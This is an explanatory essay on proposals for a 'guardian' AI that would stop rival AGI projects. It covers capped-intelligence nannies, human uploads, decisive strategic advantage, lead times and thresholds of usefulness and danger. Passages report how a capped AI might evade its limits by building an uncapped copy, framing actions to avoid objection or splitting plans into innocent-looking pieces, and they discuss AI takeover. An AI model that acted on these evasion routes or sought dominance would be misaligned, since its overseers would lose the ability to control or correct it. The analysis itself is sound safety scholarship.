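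A fairly limited AI might help a superpower to take control. Turchin and colleagues cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI that never improves itself could still gain a decisive strategic advantage if it were good at designing weapons or at military and political planning. A superpower could give such an AI access to its secret information, money and nuclear weapons. They suggest that even a narrow AI, one skilled at a single kind of task, might be enough if it calculated how to launch a nuclear strike that would probably bring no retaliation. On this account, a guardian backed by a superpower needs very little intelligence, but using it might lead to nuclear war. Turchin and colleagues also warn that other countries might strike first if they learned that someone was building an AI to take over the world.

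Governments willing to give an AI such authority could give it to human inspectors instead, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would. Goertzel preferred an AI because he considered government regulators slow and unsophisticated. Goertzel and Pitt give a stronger reason in their argument against banning AGI research. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away but would find it much harder to discover a secret AGI project. Officials would also struggle to define what they were banning. Goertzel and Pitt believed that AGI differs in kind from narrow AI, but they could not offer a rigorous test of whether a particular chatbot or household robot was a step towards AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise such tests, reached no definite conclusions, and recommended looser methods of evaluation.

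A guardian would have to keep judging such cases all over the world, and more cameras or robots wouldn't improve its judgement. Limits on computing power avoid much of the problem, but only while building an AGI takes a large data centre. Once smaller computers were enough, the guardian would have to understand what each program was for. It would then need more intelligence over time, even if its authority stayed the same.

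Turchin and colleagues distinguish four levels of AI Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a universal ban on self-improving AI. A more capable version would be a large AI built by an international project, relying more on extensive stored knowledge than on reasoning. They also describe "AI police", a network of narrow AIs that look for dangerous systems. The most capable version is Goertzel's Nanny, which they regard as a superintelligence as hard to control as any other. They hope that some weaker system could control AI research while remaining under human control.

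### Whether a cap makes the guardian safe

Much of the appeal of a mildly superhuman guardian is that a weaker system should be easier to control. Goertzel found wholly implausible the suggestion that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that kept its friendly goals while improving itself. He argued that creating something massively more intelligent than people involves uncertainty that is probably impossible to remove, whereas building the Nanny is "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering problem. He thought people could do it in a couple of decades if they really tried.

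The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, according to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the idea. They argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. One person who replied to Althaus supported this view by arguing that an AI with capped intelligence and full control of the world would pose most of the same dangers as an uncapped one. Even if the AI never modified itself, this person argued, its goals could drift as the world changed and its definitions came to mean something different.

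The same critic found loopholes in the rule against actions that most people would oppose. The Nanny could present an action in a way that makes people less likely to object, or divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. But the critic thought a temporary ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard during development and testing.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) thought the Nanny had promise but were unsure whether anyone could make it work. Its goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other AIs from taking control, and to do so without harming people. They doubted that such goals would be much easier to define than those of an unrestricted AI. They also noted that an AI might treat a limit on self-improvement as a problem to solve, or might obey the limit but build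 a copy without it. They still thought such limits could help control less sophisticated systems.

Goertzel replied to such worries that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them. He wrote that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, and that people are not built as rational pursuers of goals. He admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret a vague goal, including the goal of being open to correction. He replied "Oops" to the objection that someone might see a fatal flaw just after the Nanny started, when nobody could undo the mistake.

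These criticisms are about safety, so a capped system might still stop rivals. But they remove much of the reason for the cap. A mildly superhuman system that controlled the world's robots and surveillance could do terrible harm without being any cleverer. Its limited intelligence would help most before anyone gave it that control, when people could still test it and shut it down. Goertzel himself advised learning how the Nanny behaved before giving it too much power.

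### A human upload as the guardian

Copying a person might be one way to get a guardian with limited intelligence and acceptable goals. In the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin argues that Goertzel's system would be too intelligent to control and proposes using a human upload, a working copy of a person's mind on a computer. The copy would run on most of the world's computers and police AI by watching for dangerous projects.

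An upload would start with human values and an understanding of context, and people know a good deal about how human minds go wrong. Its makers could choose someone who had spent years studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and who didn't mind having many copies made and restarted. Turchin also expects an upload to be bad at improving itself. Its working memory would be no larger than a living person's, so it could not hold in mind the workings of its own program, which would take up about a million gigabytes.

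Turchin lists many objections to his own idea, including that people abuse power, rebel and become depressed, and that an upload might feel like a slave or a prisoner. He answers that human misbehaviour is not the default and that developers could find problems by testing and correct them with the help of narrow AI. He leaves the ethical objection to enslaving a person in a computer largely unanswered. It would also be hard to test how someone behaves with power over the whole world, because nobody has ever held it.

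Uploading technology may not arrive in time. Turchin notes that after 30 years of work researchers still could not model the nervous system of a nematode worm, although they knew all its connections. He therefore considers building a system that reproduces what each part of the brain does, without copying every neuron, and adjusting it until it behaves like a particular person. This would be quicker but would give less assurance that the system has the person's values. In the solution he considers most probable, which involves no upload, the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, would use narrow AI and the resources of a nuclear superpower to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

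Sotala and Yampolskiy also suggest that if a research group uploaded itself before anyone else did, it could run much faster than the rest of humanity, giving it extra time to work on AI safety. The group would have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. They also expect that AIs that are easier to modify could eventually outperform uploads, although uploads might help people control those AIs for a while.

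### Speed and numbers in place of quality

Sped-up researchers might be able to do work that would take ordinary researchers decades. Arbital's example of fifty uploaded researchers depends on this. So does a 2017 estimate, by Rob Bensinger and a researcher at MIRI, of how hard it would be to develop nanotechnology as capable as the machinery of living cells. They didn't publish their draft, but Bensinger later quoted its figures.

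They imagined fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the twentieth century, working in five teams with plenty of laboratory technicians and other staff. They gave these teams a 50% chance of developing, within 25 years, nanotechnology good enough to have given a group a decisive advantage in 2017. This estimate assumed that AI algorithms got no better than they were in 2017. They would have been very surprised if a single team of ten von Neumanns had needed more than 500 years.

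The two also estimated that a more realistic organisation, with $10 billion and a leader who could attract top researchers, such as Elon Musk, would have a 15% chance of success in 10 years and a 40% chance in 25 years. With $20 billion and 50 years, the chance rose to 85%. Bensinger concluded that developing nanotechnology doesn't require qualitatively superhuman thinking and that people are simply short of time. He didn't think humanity had the technology to pause AI progress indefinitely, but thought it readily could if it were able to run a thousand copies of its best researchers at a thousand times normal speed.

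Five teams working for 25 years do 125 team-years of work. If a rival would have an AGI in two years, the same teams could do only ten team-years at normal speed, so they would have to run 12.5 times faster to keep a 50% chance of success. If the work took 500 team-years, they would have to run 50 times faster. At normal speed, finishing 125 team-years of work in two years would take about 63 teams, or roughly 625 von Neumanns, if the work divided perfectly. That is unlikely, because the researchers would have to solve the scientific puzzle, carry out difficult computations and build tools for making better tools, and Bensinger and his colleague expected progress on each to depend on the others.

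The calculation also assumes that all the work speeds up, but experiments and construction would not. If they took up a fifth of the original 25 years, they would last five years however quickly the teams thought, and the rival would finish first. To meet a two-year deadline, the physical work would have to take less than 8% of the original schedule. If it took one year, or 4%, the teams would have to do 24 years of thinking in the remaining year, so they would need to think 24 times faster rather than 12.5. Extra laboratories would help only with experiments that don't depend on each other's results.

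Turchin doubts that speed does much even for thought. He estimates that running an upload 1,000 times faster would improve its performance by a factor of roughly log(1000), which is between 3 and 10 depending on the base. If research worked like that, a 12.5-fold improvement would require running about 5,800 times faster with base 2, and far faster with a larger base. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary research. An upload running 1,000 times faster would do almost three years of thinking in a day, and a scientist usually achieves far more in three years than in a few days. Turchin's rule works better for problems so hard that people make little progress however long they think.

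Bensinger called the draft's figures rough and intuitive, and they aren't based on a formal model. He and his colleague also knew that some experts considered this kind of nanotechnology much more difficult than they did. Their estimate also depends on surprise. They doubted that the technology would be decisive if people developed it gradually over decades, because leaks, regulation and competitors would make it harder for one group to pull ahead. A guardian project that started today would have to worry about rivals using AI to do the same research.

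Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that a weak guardian would be enough. None of the fifty minds would be more intelligent than von Neumann, but the sped-up group could be strongly superhuman. The calculation therefore suggests that a guardian would need superhuman output, even if it didn't need superhuman genius. The group would also be dangerous if misaligned, since it could invent a decisive weapon.

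Bensinger doesn't think the weakest AGI able to do science could carry out a pivotal act. By such an AGI he means one at least as productive as a human scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science. He expects developers to move quickly from there to far more powerful AIs, which could carry out a pivotal act within a few years.

Copies help most with watching rivals, and the numbers needed for that are easier to work out. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there were about 200 chip factories in the world, and that large data centres, supercomputers, scientific centres and internet hubs numbered in the thousands. If a guardian had to watch 5,000 sites, with twenty inspectors on duty at each one day and night, it would need 100,000 copies of an AI with no more than ordinary human ability, or about 420,000 people working 40 hours a week.

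But copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes. If two independent inspectors each miss one hidden project in ten, the chance that both miss a given project is one in a hundred. Two identical inspectors may miss the same projects, in which case the second adds nothing. A hundred thousand copies could watch every known site and still all fall for the same disguise. The guardian would need different kinds of inspectors, or at least one inspector able to see through the disguise.

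### Rivals that have no cap

The main objection to a capped guardian is that its rivals can keep improving after it stops. Goertzel answered the question of how the Nanny would recognise and stop something smarter than itself by comparing the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. Presumably the supervisor would understand what the chimps were making long before they finished it.

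This reply relies on an enormous gap in intelligence. But when Goertzel argued that people could build the Nanny within a few decades, he referred to a "slightly superhuman" system. Such a system would not be like a person among chimps, because it would be supervising billions of people, some with powerful AI tools. He needs the Nanny to be modest enough to build soon and intelligent enough to outclass everyone on Earth, and he doesn't show that one system could be both.

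The Nanny might also arrive too late. One reader of Goertzel's essay expected several human-level AGIs, some of them warlike, to emerge at around the same time, and thought the Nanny might not be the most powerful. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that developers might be able to build either a Nanny or a rapidly self-improving AI from the same technology, such as OpenCog, the open-source AGI project they worked on. A team building a Nanny could then end up racing a more reckless team that had started from the same code.

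Sotala and Yampolskiy thought a global network of mildly superhuman AIs might detect an AI beginning a rapid rise in intelligence and stop it. But they warned that even if the network were a hundred times more intelligent than a network of people, a more sophisticated AI might still overcome it. Goertzel and Pitt agreed that a community of AGIs could not protect itself against a member that suddenly became much more powerful than the rest. But they thought the others might have time to respond, because the runaway AI might find it hard to seize the resources they held.

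Defenders of the capped guardian can reply that it never has to defeat a superintelligence if it prevents anyone from building one. A rival project has to pass through lower levels of capability before it can surpass the guardian, and the guardian could find and stop it during that time. Goertzel relied on this when he answered the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek power and resources. He said that Omohundro's argument applied to an AI competing with others of roughly equal power, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone sneaked past its defences. Turchin similarly answered the worry that uploads would help others create a superintelligence by saying that the upload would stop them.

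Both replies assume that the guardian notices a rival AI in time. Suppose it inspects every site once every 30 days. If a hidden AI needs a year to rise from human level to the guardian's level, the guardian will have about twelve chances to find it. If the AI needs only two days, there is about a 7% chance that an inspection falls within them. Continuous monitoring would help, but only at sites the guardian knows about.

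The cap could be loosened. Goertzel's Nanny is inhibited from improving itself rapidly, which seems to leave room for slow improvement. That might be enough against rivals that also improve slowly, but not against an AI that improves in a sudden burst. To keep up with such an AI, the guardian's makers would have to let it improve rapidly too. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought an arms race might give people a considerable incentive to loosen or remove such restraints. A guardian without these restraints would be the kind of self-improving AI that Goertzel proposed the Nanny to avoid.

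## The case that the lead over rivals decides, not the level of ability

A guardian AI's rivals keep improving, so some people who study competition between AI developers care more about how far ahead the leading system is than about how intelligent it is.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of his chapter for an online reading group, a project gains this advantage when the gap between its capability and that of other projects is big enough. No level of intelligence guarantees the advantage, because a system that is dominant one year could be ordinary the next.

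Bostrom thought that whoever held such an advantage might use it to create a singleton, a single global decision-maker strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. A guardian would be a singleton with a narrow purpose. Sebastian Hagen, a member of the reading group, pointed out that the first AGI wouldn't have to be the only one. It could leave other AIs alone unless they became too powerful. It would still need to be far stronger than the others to enforce that limit.

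The size of the lead depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It also depends on how fast ideas spread, whether governments regulate or confiscate the leader's gains, and how easy it is to stay ahead. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

Bostrom thought that a short head start could be enough if progress accelerates. Suppose a project's capability first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind. Three months in, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. After five doublings, at about eleven and a half months, it is almost nine times as capable. If the doubling time had stayed at six months, the ratio would have stayed at 1.4.

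The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, didn't expect AI to develop so abruptly. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that the team would only have to overcome the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed that a very fast change could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

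A guardian might need less than Christiano's 10,000-fold increase because it only has to overcome whatever protects the rival projects. A start-up may rely on ordinary building security and lawyers, but a state project may have an army protecting it.

Grace also noted that AI could become extremely capable without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties could control different copies of the same system. If a company sold access to its best model, its rivals could use the model's abilities too. A guardian's makers would therefore have to keep its most useful abilities to themselves, or at least limit what outsiders could do with them.

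### A guardian one step ahead

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model of the race that numbers the capability levels of frontier AI. Today's frontier is at CL-1, the next is CL-2, and so on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that people who want to race imagine a level, CL-N, at which an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with a weaker system, even one at CL-(N−1). But if progress is more continuous, a lead of one level may never be enough. An actor might need to be at CL-30 while its competitors are at CL-15.

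On this model, a guardian at CL-30 could probably overwhelm a rival that had only today's AI but might not be able to stop one at CL-29. A guardian at CL-15 might more easily stop rivals still at CL-1, although it would be far less capable than the CL-30 guardian. These levels are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much ability separates one from the next or whether a 14-level lead would be enough.

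A single step in AI capability may not be decisive, because armies need equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics is progressing too slowly for a slightly better AI to produce them quickly.

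In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that competitors only need enough ability to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the ability to dominate it. This is an even bigger problem for a guardian, because a rival project could succeed by staying hidden until it finished its AGI.

The model fits best where the guardian has to fight or outwit its rivals. If a government gives the guardian access to a data centre, a fixed level of ability may be enough to understand what the computers are doing. The rival's AI then matters less, though it could still matter if it could forge the records. The lead is therefore less important if governments cooperate than if a company acts alone.

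### How sudden the change would be

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage under two conditions. It would have to bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, and it would have to undermine other countries' deterrents, above all their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity. They would also have time to see where the leading project was heading and interfere with it.

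Katzke and Futerman assume such a leap only for the sake of argument, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right. One danger is that people are most likely to lose control of an AI when its capabilities grow very rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar reply to people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. An explosion might create an enormous gap in capability, but no country would have a decisive advantage if nobody controlled the winning system. A guardian that pulled ahead this way might be able to stop every rival without being under anyone's control.

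Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a leap in AI ability. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would mean complete dominance. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

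Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, which is roughly how he concludes that a lead of one to three years would be decisive.

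The coalition won after turning its research into aircraft and guided bombs and training people to use them. A developer with a year's lead in AI would still need factories to turn its designs into equipment. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories, which would remove much of the delay. For a lead of only months, his argument relies on weapons that need less manufacturing, such as superhuman hacking and limited drone swarms. Hacking is the most relevant of these to a guardian, because a successful attack on a rival's servers could stop its project without an army.

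*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls views like Aschenbrenner's the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI systems will eventually do most or all of the work of improving AI, so human researchers will no longer limit the pace. Any gap between the leader and its rivals will then widen at an accelerating rate. The leader's AI can in effect become a guardian, because the leader can use it to develop new weapons and stop every other AI programme by threat or attack.

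Some supporters of the doctrine would rather negotiate from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. These countries would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in their affairs. The guardian would then need a large enough lead to persuade rivals that they couldn't win, which may be smaller than the lead needed to defeat them.

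The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI research will speed itself up in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the question as open. They note that scaling up computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. But AI systems might keep discovering more efficient algorithms, and those gains may not diminish, in which case a leader could pull far ahead.

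### From months to a multiple

If a measure of AI capability doubles every T months and a rival trails the leader by L months, the leader's score is 2^(L/T) times the rival's. With a doubling time of four months, about the recent rate on METR's older tasks, a four-month lead makes the leader's score 2 times the rival's, a one-year lead 8 times, and a two-year lead 64 times.

| Lead | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 4 months | Doubling time of 2 months |
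|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The formula works only if both developers improve at the same steady rate. Even then, it gives a ratio of scores, which is a poor guide to power. If the guardian has a 50% time horizon of sixteen hours and a rival developer's AI has one of two hours, the guardian can do longer tasks without help, but it isn't eight times as likely to win a contest. The rival's staff could divide a sixteen-hour job into shorter tasks and check each result. The rival might also have enough chips to run many more copies of its AI.

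A small ratio between two systems' abilities can also be decisive. If breaking into a well-defended network takes ten hours of unbroken work, a system that can manage twelve may succeed where one that can manage eight usually fails, although the ratio is only 1.5. Predicting who would win therefore also requires knowing which tasks the guardian has to do and whether their difficulty falls between the two systems' abilities.

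The lead needed for dominance may also shrink as progress speeds up. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff, which he described as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough for dominance during and after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so he concluded that a developer had a reasonable chance of keeping one long enough to dominate.

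Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has ten ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If general progress accelerates until the rival gains a hundred a year, the same ten ideas give the leader a lead of about five weeks.

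The leader could keep its lead if its own discoveries sped up as much as everyone else's and it kept them secret. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its lead in time would shrink sharply. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

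In the formula, a guardian 8 times as capable as its rivals has a lead of twelve months if ability doubles every four months, but only six months if it doubles every two. Its makers would then have half as long to use the same advantage. Whether that matters depends on how much of the work of stopping rivals also speeds up. Hacking might, but negotiating access to foreign data centres probably wouldn't.

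Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research was concentrated enough. He guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably achieve one. A reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as technological progress, which would make it easier to hoard ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough.

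### How long present leads are

Leads between today's developers seem to be closer to months than to years. MIRI's treaty proposal estimated that America leads China by six months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's AI can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A six-month lead could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, but Aschenbrenner thinks that without one the lead would have to be at least a year.

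A guardian's lead also depends on its closest rival, which could be another company in the same country. If an American company were six months ahead of every Chinese developer but two months ahead of another American one, its factor over its strongest rival would be only 1.4. The American government might be able to stop the domestic rival by law, and the company's lead would then be the full six months.

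The length of a lead is also hard to measure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists how to measure an American lead among about 400 unanswered questions. Public scores don't cover unreleased models like those METR found in use at Anthropic. Suppose one company releases its model a month after finishing it and another waits five months. If the two models come out on the same day with equal scores, the companies seem level, although the second was four months ahead. A company could overestimate its lead and use its guardian against a rival whose secret system was just as strong.

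Even a real lead may not last long enough to protect anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition of decisive strategic advantage, under which an actor must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this will be possible. They accept that the United States might get powerful AI significantly before other countries, and that a small lead could compound into a much larger one. But rivals might expect to catch up eventually or gain some other advantage, and Patell and Guest think this expectation could make rivals less likely to start a war, since they would only have to wait.

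A successful guardian could prevent its rivals from catching up. If it stopped every rival project while it was a year ahead, it wouldn't have to outpace them again each year. The lead therefore matters most when the guardian first acts, and afterwards only against projects it has missed.

### Ways to lose a lead

A rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to repeat the work of building it. A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold what it has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a framework with five levels of cybersecurity, in which only the highest can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

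Suppose a guardian's makers are a year ahead, which is a factor of 8 if the doubling time is four months. A rival steals their newest model two months after they finish it and takes another month to get it running. The makers' lead falls to three months, a factor of about 1.7. The rival would still need enough chips to run many copies and enough skill to improve the model. But besides shortening the lead, the theft would give the rival an AI as dangerous as the guardian.

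Aschenbrenner has great faith in the power of a lead, but he worried that America could easily lose it. He thought America's better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the algorithms and match American capabilities. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might get through it faster by being less cautious.

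Bostrom thought a rival could watch the leader closely and still need months to switch to the better approach. A member of the reading group doubted this and asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. Another member replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method was inferior, or might have computers the code wasn't suited to. These delays would matter a great deal in a takeoff lasting weeks but very little in one lasting years.

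Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it may be able to get as an ordinary customer. A guardian's makers could prevent this by not selling access to the guardian. If they needed the income to stay ahead, they could sell a weaker model, and rivals could then copy only that. Rivals might also use sabotage or military force to slow the leader down.

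The makers might choose to give up part of their lead. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that America could "cash in" some of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A six-month pause would cut a two-year lead to eighteen months, and the factor would fall from 64 to about 23. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put the rival four months ahead. A guardian with a short lead would therefore be weaker against its rivals and also harder to make safe, because its makers couldn't stop to test it without risking the lead.

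### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever made. That lead was longer than any Aschenbrenner thinks a superpower would need in AI, yet it did not stop the Soviet project.

People disagree about whether the United States could have stopped it. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Joshua Fox suggested that America could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly building more. Another participant thought this unlikely. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. Without intercontinental missiles, America would have had to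 get bombers past a fairly good Soviet air force. The same participant guessed that Stalin would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

On this account, the bomb was a great advance, but the United States couldn't deliver enough of its power. A guardian AI could have the same problem if it could design decisive weapons but nobody had built them yet. It would be better placed if it acted through computer networks, where it could copy itself much faster than anyone could build bombs and aircraft.

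The other explanation is that American leaders were unwilling to use their advantage. In the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one participant guessed that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have prevented the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons, but didn't press its advantage. The participant asked to hear from someone who knew the history better. John von Neumann, who advised the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to study nuclear war, strongly supported a preventive war at the time.

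Larks, another member of Grace's reading group, suggested that leaders might hold back because they are averse to risk. The United States government probably wouldn't have launched an attack that had a 50% chance of making the country dominant and a 50% chance of destroying it. An AI less averse to risk might have. This is a reason to think that a guardian could do more with a given lead than a human government would, and also a reason to fear the guardian.

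The United States tried to end the competition by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan, an international organisation linked to the United Nations would have controlled all nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The Soviet Union refused. One member of the reading group thought this was because other countries could outvote the communist states in the United Nations. The American nuclear monopoly was evidently not enough to make the Soviet government accept. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would depend on a rival believing it had already lost, but Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could catch up.

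Spies helped the Soviet bomb project, and von Neumann was confident even during the Second World War that they had obtained many details of the American bomb's design. The American lead therefore began to shrink before the first test. A guardian AI's lead might shrink in the same way if someone stole its weights during development.

The United States never attacked the Soviet bomb project, so it is unclear whether a four-year lead was enough to stop it. The case does show that a monopoly doesn't stop a rival unless the leader is willing and able to use it for that purpose. The bomb was also badly suited to the task because it could destroy a laboratory but not find one, whereas a guardian AI might be able to do both.

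The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by building a bomb that worked, without having to match the American arsenal. A rival AI project would likewise be dangerous as soon as it could build a misaligned AGI, even if the guardian was by then far more capable. The guardian's lead is useful only if it lets the guardian find and stop the project before that point.

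## Whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous

A long lead over rivals doesn't protect a guardian's makers from the guardian. Yudkowsky expects that any AI able to stop every rival project could also kill everyone if it were misaligned. Several of his critics instead expect AI to become very useful against the danger well before it could kill everyone.

### Two thresholds

The usefulness threshold is how capable an AI must be to end the danger of someone building a catastrophic AGI. The danger threshold is how capable a misaligned AI must be to cause the catastrophe itself. If AI reaches the usefulness threshold first, people can use it for a time without having to trust its goals. If it reaches the danger threshold first, they will have to align it before using it against rivals, and a mistake could kill everyone.

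Even if progress is smooth, AI could become useful enough either before or after it becomes dangerous. Suppose ability doubles every four months and the two thresholds lie at 8 and 32 times today's level. AI reaches the lower threshold in 12 months and the higher one in 20. If the lower one is the usefulness threshold, people have eight months to use the AI safely. If it is the danger threshold, then for eight months an AI could destroy the world but couldn't yet save it.

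The safe period, when AI is useful enough but not yet dangerous, lasts T × log₂(D/U) months, where T is the doubling time in months, U is the usefulness threshold and D is the danger threshold. With a doubling time of four months and a danger threshold 1.5 times as high as the usefulness threshold, the period lasts a little over two months. If D is lower than U, the result is negative and there is no safe period. Forecasters can estimate T from past progress, but they have no comparable data on the ratio of D to U.

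Gradual progress should give some warning. Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that hides its abilities. By the time an AI could develop nanotechnology, he expects people to have seen earlier systems do things that were only slightly less impressive. People would then know that the danger was close, but they would still need a way to deal with it.

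Both thresholds can also move. Better computer security raises the danger threshold, because an AI needs more skill to break out or seize resources. Government support lowers the usefulness threshold, because inspectors and police can do work that the AI would otherwise have to do, while stronger rivals raise it. The thresholds may not lie on a single scale, since an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at dealing with people. Much of the debate is about whether developers could build such an uneven system and whether it would be useful.

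### The dialogue of September 2021

Richard Ngo made the case for uneven systems to Yudkowsky in two text conversations on 5 and 8 September 2021, with Nate Soares as moderator. MIRI published the transcript with a note in which Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one reply as his main argument, because his replies depended on which points Ngo doubted.

Ngo was more hopeful partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work of alignment at some point. He proposed discussing a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be an especially dangerous job to give an AI, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered that more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He argued that anyone who could align a system well enough to do the job safely should first use a less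 demanding system for some other pivotal act.

Ngo thought an AI could be much better than people at understanding the world while being much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant lacking large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. He pointed out that people evolved to survive in harsh environments and to compete for power within their tribes, and hardly at all to do science. Genes can carry so little knowledge that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favours minds that can learn to do new things. Developers don't have to train AIs under those conditions. Ngo concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

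Yudkowsky agreed with this in a broad sense, but thought Ngo would overestimate the difference between the two skills until he understood what they have in common. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars. He expected the first good driver of red cars that training produced to be able to drive both. He didn't claim that a driver limited to red cars was impossible in principle, and he thought developers might be able to train a driver to refuse to drive blue cars.

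Yudkowsky gave human evolution as evidence. Our ancestors gained an evolutionary advantage from chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, not from nuclear power stations, yet the same brains later built nuclear power stations. Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky took its range of skills as a sign that abilities come together more than the economist Robin Hanson had expected. Ngo took it as some evidence that a system could reason without being very agentic. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 relied on a vast number of memorised shallow patterns and that he didn't expect more of the same to produce a true AGI. The two conclusions are compatible, because GPT-3 could have skills in many subjects without pursuing goals across them. It therefore didn't settle whether a stronger system would do both.

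#### Theorem-proving

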